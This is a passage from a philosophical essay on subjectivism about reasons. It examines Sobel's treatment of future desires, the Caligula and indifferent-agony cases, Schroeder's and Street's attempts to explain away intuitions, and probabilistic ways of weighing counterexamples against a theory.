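The man's future desires also depend on what he does. If he books Wednesday, there will be no pain on Tuesday for him to dislike, so he will have acted because of a dislike that never exists. The principle must therefore cover reasons that people would have if they chose differently. It can't cover all of them, because anyone could develop a craving for celery, and that doesn't mean everyone should buy some now. Sobel raises the case of someone who may or may not come to want to paint, and says he has no answer yet. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, argued that subjectivists who count future desires must accept either an implausible view about which ones matter or the conclusion that someone can have no reason to avoid future agony. Lin was more hopeful in the later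 version of the paper. Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, describes counting future desires as a significant improvement on counting only present ones, and reports having proposed a solution to this problem.

A workable rule has to count both agony and enjoyment without implying that people should acquire cravings. Counting only the desires that a choice would leave frustrated gives the right answer about the operation, since booking Tuesday leads to a frustrated desire of strength 9. But it doesn't count the woman's enjoyment of the chocolate ice cream as a reason to order it, because her liking for it will exist only if she does.

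### Caligula and the stranger's operation

The transfer principle gives Caligula no reason to spare his prisoner. It only carries a person's own later reasons back to an earlier time, and Caligula will never mind what the prisoner suffers on the rack. Suppose that the Tuesday man, who has sensibly booked his operation for Wednesday, could pass it on to a stranger who would suffer a pain of 9. Suppose also that the Tuesday man cares nothing for other people and will never feel guilty or get caught. On Sobel's account, he has a reason of strength 2 to pass the operation on and no reason not to.

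Sobel accepts results like this. He thinks some possible agents have most reason to act immorally and, in some circumstances, may have no reason at all to be moral. He still thinks they act wrongly, because he accepts in *How to be a Subjectivist* that people's attitudes don't settle what morality requires of them. His own moral theory is very demanding. Asarnow's *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value* describes it as an unusual kind of consequentialism, on which we must promote, for each person, whatever that person chooses to have promoted.

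Markovits tried to save the intuition about morality without giving up the idea that reasons depend on what people value. In *Moral Reason* (2014) she begins with an agent whose informed and coherent values give her reasons, and asks the agent to explain how they can do so. Markovits thinks the only coherent explanation is that the agent herself is valuable. Other people are valuable in the same way, so their values must give her reasons too.

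Sobel answers that a selfish agent can give a simpler explanation, that each person's considered values give that person reasons. This rule applies to everyone, and a stranger can understand it. Markovits objected that an agent who cared only about collecting stamps would be dogmatic to dismiss what everybody else cares about. Sobel agrees that the collector would be dogmatic if she thought that her values gave everyone reasons and other people's values gave nobody any. But she can allow that their values give them reasons just as hers give her reasons. Markovits also suspected that we can recognise someone's reason to benefit his own child only if we think people benefiting their children has some value that matters to everyone. Sobel notes that Markovits offers this as a suspicion, and that showing immoral people contradict themselves would take a proof. He thinks such a proof is unlikely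 because immorality "seems mean and selfish not necessarily incoherent."

Markovits and Sobel also disagree about the indifferent man. Markovits thinks he should care about his future self because he should care about every sentient being. Sobel thinks this misses how closely our reasons are connected to our own futures. It makes sense to do more to avoid our own agony than to prevent a stranger's, and we would still have reason to avoid our own if Markovits's argument for morality failed.

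Still, Sobel calls the appeal to morality the most compelling case against subjectivism. His example is stealing the gloves and shoes of a homeless person on a very cold night. Almost everyone thinks that the thief has a significant reason not to, whatever the thief cares about. In a chapter written for his collection *From Valuing to Value* (2016), Sobel argues that subjectivism comes close to matching this judgment. Most people care somewhat about others, and those who don't usually have something to lose by behaving badly, so cases in which someone has no reason at all to be moral are "extremely rare". Asarnow finds this persuasive about ordinary people. But the coherent Caligula was designed to be one of the rare cases, and Sobel accepts that he has no reason to be moral.

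Some eccentrics fall between the indifferent man and Caligula. Rawls's grass-counter harms nobody, and he will never dislike his life, so the transfer principle gives him no reason to change it. Sobel replies, much as Street does, that we have to imagine that the man knows vividly what friends and more meaningful work would be like and still never regrets his choice. Once we do, Sobel finds it less clear that the man would do better to return to the cocktail party.

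### One rule for both cases

Sobel derives both verdicts from one rule, that a person's reasons depend on that person's own attitudes over a whole life. Everyone who faces agony has a reason to avoid it, because nobody can be in agony without minding it. But a person can be cruel all their life without minding, so not everyone has a reason to be kind. Sobel is therefore not just keeping the intuitions that his theory can accommodate, though it may look that way. People are also surer of the intuition he keeps than of the one he gives up.

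But the evidence from taste supports only one of the rule's two claims. Choosing between flavours suggests that likes and dislikes give people reasons, but not that the stranger's dislike of the operation gives the Tuesday man no reason. A theory on which everyone's dislikes give everyone reasons would explain the ice cream choice just as well. Sobel would say that we are asking about the man's reasons, not the stranger's, but the man's reasons could depend on the stranger.

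Asarnow recommends a mixed view on which some reasons come from preferences and others from objective values. This view is compatible with what Sobel says about ice cream and agony, but it also allows that Caligula has a reason to stop. Sobel objects that mixed views are less unified, need an account of how to weigh the two kinds of reason, and tend to be vague about what morality requires. Asarnow answers that we can explain why nobody should harm a child out of anger without a complete moral theory. Unity counts in favour of a theory, but here it has to outweigh an intuition that Sobel himself takes very seriously.

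Lin argued in 2015 that a subjectivist theory can't guarantee that everyone has a reason to be prudent or a reason to be moral. If only present desires count, the indifferent man and Caligula seem to be in the same position, since neither has a present desire to do what we think he should. Sobel separates them with a principle that applies to a person's own future but not to other people. Most of us draw a line roughly there, because we do more to avoid our own pain than a stranger's, though few of us think the stranger's pain counts for nothing.

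## Whether the intuitions can be explained away

Sobel admits it is hard to believe that a coherent Caligula has no reason to stop. This would count less against his theory if people would find the claim hard to believe even if it were true. Explaining why people have the intuition isn't enough to establish that, because true beliefs have causes too. When Street asked readers to imagine the eccentrics more fully, she was partly trying to explain the intuition away. Mark Schroeder makes a more direct attempt that appeals to how people talk about reasons, and Street makes another that appeals to the evolution of human values.

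### Reasons too weak to mention

Schroeder is a subjectivist who thinks reasons are extremely common. In *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), he defends "Hypotheticalism", the view that people have a reason to do anything that would promote something they desire, even if it makes getting it only slightly more likely. In his *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (2010), he says the book's aim is to prove that a theory of this general kind is defensible.

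Schroeder's theory implies that people have some very silly reasons and some very nasty ones. In *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, Schroeder (2007) describes Aunt Margaret, who wants to recreate a scene from a Martha Stewart catalogue on Mars, and Cousin Lucille, who wants to be a successful axe-murderer. The theory implies that Margaret has a reason to start building a spacecraft in her backyard and that Lucille has a reason to practise her swing. Most of us would say there is no reason at all to do either.

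Schroeder answers that we usually hear "there is a reason to do that" as "there is a reason worth bothering about". We mostly talk about reasons when deciding what to do, and very weak ones don't deserve our attention. The effect is stronger if the speaker doesn't say what the reason is. There is some tiny reason to do almost anything, so a speaker who had only a tiny reason in mind would be telling us almost nothing. We expect people to be more informative, so we assume she is thinking of a fairly good reason.

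To test this, Schroeder tells the reader, "You have a reason to eat your car," which sounds obviously false. The reason he then gives is that the car contains the recommended daily allowance of iron. The claim should now sound slightly less insane, since if anything is a reason to eat a car, that is. Finally, he adds that this is about as poor as reasons get, and that the reasons against are so much better that it would be irrational even to consider the question. The claim should now sound more reasonable still. For many readers it probably does, although they have learned nothing new about cars. If so, they rejected the original sentence because of what it suggested rather than what it strictly said.

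We can try the same test on the eccentrics. "The grass-counter has a reason to go to the park" sounds odd, but less so once we add that the park has a lawn he hasn't counted, and that this is a very poor reason. But if we say "Caligula has a reason to tighten the rack" and add that the prisoner would scream louder, many people will find the claim worse, because they are now picturing the prisoner. Schroeder's explanation therefore seems more convincing for eccentrics who are merely silly than for cruel ones.

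This explanation also works only if the reasons are weak, but Caligula wants to torture people more than he wants anything else. Many subjectivists accept what Schroeder calls Proportionalism, the view that a reason is weightier if the desire behind it is stronger or if the action promotes that desire better. If they are right, Caligula's reason to torture is very strong, so we can't be overlooking it because it is too weak to mention.

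Schroeder rejects Proportionalism. He thinks a reason's weight is roughly how much weight a person ought to give it, which depends on further reasons. Suppose you see Tom come out of a library and pull a book from under his shirt. What you saw is a good reason to believe he stole it, but a worse one if Tom has an identical twin. Similarly, Lucille's desire might give her a reason that deserves almost no weight, however strong the desire is.

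The reviewer of *Slaves of the Passions* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that a subjectivist can reject Proportionalism. Schroeder says that an action promotes a desire only if it makes the desired thing more likely than it already is. On this view, if you already have a 50 per cent chance of getting what you want, you have no reason to take an option that would give you a 49 per cent chance, but some reason to take one that would give you 51. The reviewer argues that you should have more reason to take the second option whatever chance you start with, so how well an action promotes a desire does affect the weight of the reason. The reviewer adds that people have preferences among things, not just a list of separate desires, and that a subjectivist would naturally conclude that people have more reason to pursue what they prefer.

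Schroeder can still say that a reason's weight depends on more than preferences, but Street and Sobel can't easily use his explanation. Street settles conflicts between an agent's judgments by which judgments are deeper, and Sobel measures the reason to avoid a pain by how much the person dislikes it. On either view, Caligula's reason to torture is presumably strong.

More basically, Schroeder's explanation covers only why people overlook reasons that exist, such as the grass-counter's reason to count or the anorexic's reason to starve. The complaint in the three-line argument, however, is that subjectivism leaves reasons out. A tendency to overlook weak reasons can't explain why people would think the man indifferent to agony has a reason to avoid it if he has none. If anything, Schroeder's point helps Parfit. If people hear "he has no reason to avoid the agony" as "he has no reason worth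 mentioning", they are hearing a weaker claim that should be easier to accept, yet most of them still think it is plainly false.

Schroeder accommodates the missing reasons. Suppose you want to get home by six and there are two equally pretty routes, one with a 1 per cent chance of getting you there in time and one with no chance. You have some reason to take the first, so an action can promote a desire while doing very little for it. Perhaps acting morally does at least that much for any desire a person could have. If so, everyone has a reason to act morally, and because Schroeder rejects Proportionalism, he can say that this reason is weighty. He admits that he would still have to explain why acting morally promotes every desire.

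The same approach might give the indifferent man a reason to avoid agony, since he could hardly finish a crossword while in agony. But it seems strange for his reason to avoid agony to come from the crossword.

### Does Schroeder believe his own theory?

Parfit wrote in *On What Matters* that Schroeder's worries about such examples seem to show that he "does not really accept his own view". In *What Matters about Meta-ethics?*, Schroeder replied that he had only acknowledged the force of apparent counterexamples and tried to explain it away. He thought philosophy had little hope of progress unless people with different theories could agree that an example was compelling while disagreeing about why.

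Schroeder is right about this. In the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game show, contestants double their chance of winning by switching doors. Many people who have worked through the proof still feel that switching makes no difference, and nobody accuses them of rejecting the proof. Parfit himself did something similar when he explained why so many people wrongly think that desires provide all our reasons.

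Schroeder needs to say which intuitions a theory may explain away. He distinguishes two kinds of philosopher who think that normative facts can be analysed in non-normative terms. "Conservative" ones, like himself, are surer that some things matter than that the analysis is right, and would give up the analysis if the two conflicted, while "flamboyant" ones would keep it. A conservative could be tempted to treat an intuition as essential when the theory fits it and as an illusion when it doesn't. The car example partly guards against this, because readers can check how each version of the claim sounds, whatever theory they hold.

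### Street's evolutionary dilemma

Street's evolutionary explanation, if it worked, would cover intuitions about all the strange but coherent agents. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) starts from the premise that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Most people think they have reason to stay alive, look after their children and return favours. Creatures who thought the opposite would have left few descendants.

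Street thinks that selection acted on simple tendencies, such as a chimpanzee's feeling that a threat to its offspring calls for a response, rather than on fully formed moral opinions. She thinks these tendencies shaped the judgments people later made. If we had evolved more like lions, men might feel that they sometimes ought to kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. Street admits that this evolutionary story is speculative, and she makes her argument conditional on something like it being true.

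Realists then have to say how natural selection is related to the independent truths about value that they believe in. If there is no relation, Street argues, most of our judgments about value are probably wrong, since it would take extraordinary luck for natural selection to have led us to the truth. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. A realist may hope that careful reflection has corrected our errors. Street replies that we can assess some values only by relying on others, and natural selection influenced those as well.

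Realists might instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could recognise what they had reason to do. Parfit made this suggestion, comparing our ability to respond to reasons with the cheetah's speed and the giraffe's neck. Street answers that this is a scientific hypothesis and that there is a better one. People who judged that they should care for their children left more descendants because they cared for their children. This would have happened whether or not the judgment was true, so its truth adds nothing to the explanation.

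Street's hypothesis also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as the tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. A realist who rejects this tendency can't say that our ancestors acquired it by recognising a truth.

Street concludes that we should give up realism. If what is valuable depends on what we value, it is no surprise that our judgments about value are often right.

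Street's argument is about realism in general, but we can apply it to the eccentrics. Creatures who took steps to avoid future injury would have outlived creatures who didn't. So we would be inclined to think that future agony is worth avoiding, whether or not it gives a reason to someone who doesn't care about it. Our verdict on Caligula could come from the advantages of living among people who return favours and punish harm. The grass-counter's hobby would have been useless to our ancestors. Street makes a similar point about why nobody thinks that something's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

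This explanation has a gap. Natural selection would have favoured people who avoided their own agony, but it is less clear why it would have favoured any opinion about what an indifferent man has reason to do, since our ancestors presumably never met one. Perhaps we form a judgment about ourselves and extend it to him without thinking. That is plausible, but it is a psychological claim, and Street would need separate evidence for it. It also concerns the step that Parfit and the subjectivists disagree about.

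### Street on pain

Street expects realists to reply that pain, at least, is bad regardless of anyone's attitudes. She considers the proposal that a sensation is a pain only if the creature having it unreflectively takes the sensation to count in favour of doing something to stop it.

A realist who rejects this proposal faces much the same objection that Sobel made to objectivist accounts of pain. In Street's example, a drug makes a patient stop minding a sensation and then begin to like it, so that he hardly seems to have a reason to get rid of it. If the realist accepts the proposal, a sensation counts as pain only if the creature reacts against it, and Street concludes that the badness of pain depends on an evaluative attitude after all. Evolution explains why we have that attitude. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain* (Bramble 2017) quotes a passage in which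 Street asks how many descendants a creature would leave if it relished the sensation of its bones breaking.

Parfit had already accepted that pain is bad only if someone dislikes it, but still thought that future agony gives the indifferent man a reason now. To challenge that claim, Street has to rely on her general dilemma.

### Two ways to explain why we get things right

Chappell answered the general dilemma in *Knowing What Matters* by distinguishing two ways of explaining why our judgments about value are reliable. A "substantive" explanation combines facts about what caused the judgments with claims about what is valuable. For example, evolution made us averse to suffering, and suffering is bad, so evolution made us averse to something bad. A "constitutive" explanation shows that our judgments tend to be right because of what makes them true. Street can give a constitutive explanation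 because she thinks our attitudes make them true. Chappell says realists can give only a substantive explanation, but don't need a constitutive one.

The obvious objection is that the substantive explanation assumes that suffering is bad, which is one of the judgments in dispute. Chappell defends relying on this assumption much as Gibbard defended trusting our own norms, arguing that nobody could justify all their values at once without relying on any of them.

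Chappell also thinks evolution is irrelevant. On Parfit's view, normative facts don't cause anything, so whatever caused our beliefs about value, we could object that it would have produced the same beliefs even if the normative facts had been different.

Parfit thought the cause of a belief matters to whether it is justified. He imagined a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide whether to make someone believe that incest between siblings is wrong. If you learned that you had acquired the belief this way, you could not justifiably assume that it was true. Chappell replied that you could not simply assume it was true before you learned about the hypnotist either. He argued that you have to consider what can be said for the belief, and that the coin toss doesn't affect this.

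To support this, Chappell imagines that lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact duplicate of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The duplicate is good at mathematics by pure luck, but once he has worked through a proof, he is justified in believing the theorem.

The comparison helps less with the belief that the Tuesday man has a reason to avoid his agony. The duplicate has a proof that other mathematicians can check. Someone who wonders whether the Tuesday man has a reason can only think about the case again, relying on the same sense of what matters. Caligula could also give a substantive explanation of his own reliability, just as he could copy Gibbard's argument. So Chappell may have shown that a convinced realist can remain one after learning about evolution. An undecided reader, who was counting the intuition as evidence because it seemed true, has more cause to worry.

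Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, also argues that Street gives realists nothing new to worry about, because a realist can accept one side of Street's dilemma whether a given normative claim is true or false. We could apply this to the claim that agony is worth avoiding. If the claim is true, evolution led us to a true belief, even if it didn't do so by detecting the truth. If the claim is false, the sceptical conclusion about it is correct and a realist should accept it. This doesn't help a reader who is undecided about whether the claim is true.

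### Did we hate pain first?

Bramble questions the evolutionary story itself, in reply to the philosopher Guy Kahane, who argued that if evolution undermines any normative belief, it undermines the belief that pain is bad for us. Bramble points out that an animal that already hates pain has plenty of motivation to avoid it, and believing that pain is bad would add little to that. Kahane and Street therefore need to say that the belief is a by-product of the hatred, and that the hatred evolved because it helped animals avoid injury.

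Bramble suggests that our earliest ancestors may have hated pain before injury was painful for them. If a random mutation then made injury painful for some of them, those ancestors would have avoided injury better than their rivals. On this account, natural selection explains why injury is painful but not why our ancestors hated pain. A realist can explain the hatred by saying that pain is so obviously bad that even very simple creatures can tell.

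The hatred of pain and the painfulness of injury could also have evolved together, which would suit Kahane and Street. Bramble thinks this unlikely, because any feeling would then have worked equally well as the one animals hated, yet pain seems to deserve our hatred.

This is the weakest part of Bramble's argument, since a feeling we had evolved to hate might well seem to deserve our hatred. He replies that we want many things not to happen without finding them awful in the way that pain is awful. But Street mentions patients who say that, after certain drugs or operations, they have the same sensation as before and it no longer bothers them. If they are right, the awfulness can be separated from the sensation. Bramble also gives no biological evidence that hatred of pain came first.

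Even if it did, his early animals hated the pain they were feeling at the time, as the Tuesday man will once his pain arrives. The intuition about him is that he has a reason on Monday to avoid it, and it is easy to see why evolution would have made us care about pain in advance.

### What else these explanations would undermine

If we distrust the intuitions that count against subjectivism, we may also have to distrust the intuitions that support it. Schroeder begins his case for subjectivism with Ronnie, who loves to dance, and Bradley, who can't stand it. There will be dancing at a party tonight, which is a reason for Ronnie to go but apparently not for Bradley. Yet Schroeder has taught us to doubt claims like "that's no reason for Bradley to go." Perhaps the dancing gives everyone a slight reason to go, and Bradley's is far too weak to mention because he would have a miserable evening.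 Objectivists can already agree that Ronnie has more reason to go than Bradley does.

The evolutionary argument also threatens intuitions on both sides. A hungry animal that felt no pull towards food would starve, so we would probably feel that our desires give us reasons whether or not they do. Evolution can explain Sobel's evidence about ice cream, and his principle that future reasons count now, as easily as it can explain Parfit's claim about agony.

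Street could say that her view is safe because it doesn't require our values to match anything independent of them. But her verdict on Caligula also relies on an intuition about which values a person should be identified with, and evolution could have shaped that intuition too.

The course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) records a common response to Street, which is that her argument would apply equally to reasons for belief. Evolution presumably influenced our sense of what counts as evidence. If reasons for belief depend on our attitudes, a coherent eccentric could examine every fossil and still have no reason to believe in evolution. People who make this response find that much harder to accept than the idea that reasons for action depend on our attitudes. Street could accept this conclusion anyway, or try to show that the two kinds of reason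 differ.

The evolutionary argument may still undermine some intuitions less than others. Lions treat the young of strangers very differently than we do, and Street thinks that our moral judgments would be different if we had evolved like them. It is harder to imagine a sentient animal evolving not to mind being burnt. People also tend to be biased against outsiders, which gives us a separate reason to distrust our judgments about strangers. If evolution undermines our judgments about strangers but not those about agony, we end up close to Sobel's position.

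One can also argue that concern for oneself is easier to explain away than concern for strangers. Kahane thought the belief that pain is bad was among the easiest to explain away, because caring about one's own pain is so useful. As Bramble reports, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution can't directly explain the belief that everyone's good matters equally, because acting on it would have taken resources away from people's own families. They think our ancestors developed the ability to reason because it solved practical problems, and that this ability then led us to recognise a truth that didn't help us survive.

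Street considered the general idea that we recognise values through an ability that evolved for something else. She replied that recognising independent values would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely to have arisen by accident than the human eye. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could answer that ordinary reasoning is enough to see that one person's good matters as much as another's.

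Kahane objects that even if they are right about strangers, we would be left trying to promote everyone's good without knowing what it is. The same problem affects the verdict on Caligula. To conclude that he has a reason to stop, we need to know both that his prisoner's good matters and that the rack is bad for the prisoner, so the verdict is open to any doubt about whether agony is bad for the person who suffers it. The verdict on the Tuesday man is open to that doubt too, but it requires only that his own future should matter to him, not that other people should. Evolution can easily explain why we care about our own futures, yet most people are surer that they have reason to do so than that everyone has reason to care about strangers.

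## How much a counterexample should count against a theory

Schroeder's and Street's explanations weaken, but don't eliminate, the case for believing that the man indifferent to agony has a reason to avoid it. Unless subjectivists can accommodate this belief, as Sobel tries to, their theory still conflicts with something most people find obvious. How serious that conflict is depends partly on how sure we are of the belief and partly on how much a counterexample should count against any theory.

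### Adjusting principles and verdicts to each other

Most moral philosophers work by a method that Rawls called reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, you begin with judgments you made calmly, knowing the relevant facts and having nothing to gain from the answer. Then you look for principles that explain those judgments. When a principle and a judgment conflict, you revise one of them, and you continue until your principles and judgments agree. In the "wide" version that Rawls favoured, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, such as psychology.

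The method allows both Parfit's response to the eccentrics and Street's, because it lets you revise anything you believe. Suppose you believe that all reasons come from the agent's desires, and then you read about the man who doesn't mind next week's agony. You might give up the principle because it implies something too implausible to accept, which philosophers call a reductio. Or you might keep the principle and accept that the man has no reason to avoid the agony, which they call biting the bullet. Peter Singer complained that allowing any revision makes the method nearly empty, and it doesn't settle which of the two responses you should choose.

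Caligula could use the method of reflective equilibrium too. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath objected that someone might start from the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required, and bring the rest of his beliefs into line with it. Scanlon thinks we can accept that a person has followed the method conscientiously without accepting that his conclusions are justified. Parfit could agree, since he thinks Caligula's reasons don't depend on where Caligula's reflections end up. Street, by contrast, holds that a judgment about Caligula's reasons is true if it withstands scrutiny from his other judgments, which is close to saying that it belongs to his reflective equilibrium. She has turned a method for finding out about reasons into an account of what reasons are, and a reader can use the method without accepting that account.

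Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, argues that we should assume reflective equilibrium works only in a few fields. The clearest is grammar. Linguists ask native speakers which sentences sound right, write rules that fit most of the answers, and overrule the rest, such as the speaker who accepts "drug" as the past tense of "drag". Relying on most speakers' answers makes sense because people use a language to communicate, and they couldn't if most of them were wrong about most of its rules. Reasons may be a little like grammar. People advise and criticise one another by talking about reasons, and it is hard to see how they could if they were usually wrong about ordinary cases, such as whether a toothache is a reason to see a dentist. But nobody has had to advise a coherent eccentric, so this argument gives the least support to our intuitions about such agents, which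 are the intuitions in dispute.

### How sure the argument makes you

Some elementary probability shows what a person commits herself to by finding both premises of Parfit's argument likely. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains a rule for this that she credits to Ernest Adams. Call the uncertainty of a claim one minus its probability. The uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion can't be greater than the uncertainties of its premises added together. So if you give two premises the probabilities p1 and p2, your confidence in the conclusion must be at least

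p1 + p2 − 1.

Edgington illustrates this with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8, laid lengthwise in the box. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. The overlap represents the probability that both premises are true, and when both are true, the conclusion is too.

If you give a probability of 0.99 to the claim that the indifferent man has a reason to avoid the agony, and 0.80 to the claim that subjectivism denies it, you must give a probability of at least 0.79 to subjectivism being false. That probability could be higher, since you may have other objections to subjectivism.

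Street accepts that the man has no reason, which lowers the 0.99. If she persuades you to reduce it to 0.40, the minimum falls to 0.20. Sobel argues that subjectivism can give the man a reason, which leaves the 0.99 alone and lowers the 0.80. If he persuades you that there is only a 0.10 chance that subjectivism denies the man a reason, the minimum falls to 0.09. In either case, this argument no longer gives you much ground for thinking subjectivism false, though neither result makes it likely to be true.

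The 0.80 suits someone who hasn't decided whether Sobel's reply works. For a theory that counts only present desires, which was Parfit's target, the figure should be nearly 1, and the argument is then about as strong as a philosophical argument can be. The argument about Caligula has a different weak point, since someone might be only 0.85 sure that Caligula has a reason to stop torturing but 0.95 sure that subjectivism denies it. The minimum is then 0.80, almost the same as in the agony case, but Sobel can't reduce it by accommodating the verdict.

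The rule also applies in reverse. A subjectivist who is 0.90 sure of her theory can be at most 0.10 sure that it is false, so her probability that the theory implies the man has no reason and her probability that he has one can't add up to more than 1.10. If she is 0.80 sure of the first, she can be at most 0.30 sure of the second. These probabilities are consistent, but she should be able to consider the case and honestly say that she thinks the man probably has no reason to avoid the agony, which many subjectivists can't do.

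Long arguments give weaker support to their conclusions under this rule, because every premise adds uncertainty. Korsgaard's argument that Caligula must value his victim's humanity has at least six steps. If it had exactly six and you were 0.85 sure of each, the rule would require you to be only 0.10 sure of the conclusion. Arguing from eccentrics is appealing partly because it needs only two premises.

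### Treating the intuition as evidence

A reader may think 0.99 is too high, since she knows only that the man seems to her to have a reason, not that he has one. Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, stresses this difference between seeming true and being true. Something can still seem true after we learn that it is false, as in the Monty Hall problem.

She can instead treat the fact that she has this intuition as evidence, and ask how likely she would be to have it if subjectivism were true and if it were false. Nobody has measured these probabilities, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose she starts out 0.60 confident in subjectivism, meaning a version like Street's, on which the indifferent man has no reason. Suppose also that her probability of having the intuition is 0.95 if subjectivism is false and 0.50 if it is true, since people sometimes have mistaken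 intuitions.

The probability that subjectivism is true and she has the intuition is 0.60 × 0.50, or 0.30. The probability that it is false and she has the intuition is 0.40 × 0.95, or 0.38. Since she does have the intuition, her confidence in subjectivism should fall from 0.60 to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38), or about 0.44, so she should now lean slightly against it.

Suppose she then hears a good explanation of why people would have this intuition even if it were false, and she raises the 0.50 to 0.90. The calculation becomes 0.54 divided by 0.92, and her confidence stays near 0.59. The intuition now hardly counts against subjectivism, though it may feel as compelling as before. How compelling it feels matters only to the extent that false intuitions of this kind would feel less compelling.

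Street's evolutionary explanation should probably get less than 0.90, because it explains our concern for our own future better than it explains our judgment of someone who lacks that concern. At 0.70, the reader's credence in subjectivism would end up at about 0.53, so she would still lean towards it, but less than when she began.

If Sobel is right that his version of subjectivism implies that the man has a reason, then people are about as likely to have the intuition if that version is true as if it is false. The intuition is then no evidence against his version, and he can accommodate it without having to explain why people are mistaken.

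This calculation counts much less against subjectivism than the argument with two premises does. Parfit would say that it has the wrong starting point, because he was surer of the claim about agony than of anything that could be said for subjectivism. He saw no need to infer that claim from his own psychology, just as we don't usually infer that two and two make four from the fact that it seems so. But people as sure about agony as Parfit was can still disagree about the man who doesn't mind it, which doesn't happen with small sums. An undecided reader seems right to ask where her 0.99 came from.

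### Why ten eccentrics may be no better than one

How much the number of eccentrics counts against subjectivism depends on whether our intuitions about them are independent. They are independent if, once we know whether subjectivism is true, having one of them doesn't make us any more likely to have the others. If three cases were independent in this sense and each counted as much as the agony case, the reader who started at 0.60 would fall to about 0.18.

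That seems very unlikely. The Tuesday man, the man indifferent to all future agony and the anorexic are all about to do themselves terrible harm, and someone who recoils from one of them will almost certainly recoil from the other two. If the same concern for a person's own future produces all three reactions, an error in that concern would affect all of them. Their agreement would then add little evidence, and the reader should stay close to 0.44.

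Our reaction to Caligula comes at least partly from sympathy with his victims and anger at cruelty, which the Tuesday man's operation doesn't involve. If the two reactions came from entirely separate sources and were equally strong evidence, together they would lower the reader's confidence in the theory to about 0.29. The right figure is probably between 0.29 and 0.44, because both reactions may reflect a general habit of assuming that an eccentric must at some level share our concerns, whether for his own future or for his victims.

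People can also count the same intuition twice without noticing. Suppose an objectivist decides from the agony case that reasons don't depend on desires, infers that the anorexic must have a reason to eat, and then presents the anorexic as a further counterexample. Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, proposed a rule against this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the rule is that the background theories supporting a principle must rest on judgments other than the ones the principle was meant to explain. Otherwise, the theories give the principle no additional support.

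The order in which readers meet the cases may also matter. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that professional philosophers' judgments changed with the order and wording of the examples, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. They weren't studying the eccentrics, but a reader usually meets Caligula after several pages about men who overlook their own agony, and by then she may be used to saying that people have reasons they don't care about.

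### When the theory should win

Weatherson argues that philosophers often give up good theories too quickly. His main example is the theory that knowledge is justified true belief. Suppose a woman reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but most philosophers deny that she knows the time. Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, and epistemologists have generally treated them as fatal to the theory. Moral philosophers are more willing to keep a theory despite apparent counterexamples. Utilitarianism seems to imply that it could be right to punish an innocent person, and its defenders often answer that this is one of the rare things that seem wrong but aren't.

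Weatherson thinks the moral philosophers have the better practice, and he gives four tests for a theory. It should conflict with as few intuitions about cases as possible, especially strong ones. It shouldn't have unacceptable consequences of a more general sort, such as making the best decision depend on how someone describes the options. It should explain its subject in terms that matter for theory, and it should be simple. A theory can fail the first test badly and still be the best available if its rivals do worse on the others. He claims only that Gettier's cases alone don't refute the old theory of knowledge, not that the theory is likely to win. Nearly a quarter of the roughly 1,000 philosophers who answered a question about this in 2020 accepted or leaned towards the old theory.

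We often correct intuitions in this way. People once thought whales were fish, because living in water seemed to be the important thing fish had in common. Weatherson points out that people could have corrected this without learning anything new about whales, by learning enough about fish to see that whales didn't belong with them.

Subjectivism at first seems a good candidate for the same treatment. It traces every reason to a single source and gives sensible answers about almost everyone who has ever lived. The people it seems to get wrong are imaginary and extremely strange, and Weatherson notes that many philosophers give less weight to a counterexample the more fantastic it is. On this view, we should accept whatever the theory that does best on other cases implies about the Tuesday man.

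This defence of subjectivism faces two difficulties. First, the intuition about agony is one of the strongest anyone has, however odd the man may be, and Weatherson agrees that violating a strong intuition counts more against a theory. Second, if Parfit is right that subjectivism implies that nobody has any reason to want anything for its own sake, the theory also conflicts with what most of us believe about our own lives. Weatherson allows a theory to be "reformist" but not "revolutionary", and subjectivists and objectivists disagree about which subjectivism is.

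The appeal to simplicity is also less neutral than it looks. Weatherson borrows David Lewis's idea that a word tends to mean whatever natural, theoretically important property best fits the way people use it, even if the fit is imperfect. He can defend the old theory of knowledge because no other natural property seems to fit our use of "know" any better. But an objectivist about reasons, like Parfit, will say that the irreducible property of counting in favour of something fits our use of "reason" better than the subjectivist's property does, and that it applies to the indifferent man's agony as well as to ordinary cases. This property has no parts, so it is hard to think of a simpler one. A subjectivist will deny that it exists. So we can't use simplicity to defend subjectivism against the intuition until we have decided whether there are irreducibly normative facts, which was a large part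 of the original dispute.

### Are intuitions evidence at all?

Robert Cummins, whom Weatherson discusses, thought that philosophers shouldn't rely on intuitions because nobody can calibrate them. Galileo's contemporaries could test his telescope by pointing it at a distant mountain and then walking there, but we have no similar way to check an intuition about reasons. Ernest Sosa replied that by this standard we couldn't trust perception either, since we can't check perception as a whole without using it. Weatherson thinks the cases differ because we can check sight against touch, whereas intuitions don't divide into separate senses in the same way. If he is right, the problem of dependence is worse than it looked, because judging a second eccentric agent relies on the same faculty as judging the first.

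Some intuitions are false. People regularly judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is by itself, which is impossible. For thousands of years, slavery seemed acceptable to many people. These examples show that we need some ground for trusting the particular intuitions we rely on, but not that we should trust none. We discovered the error about slavery partly by trusting other moral intuitions.

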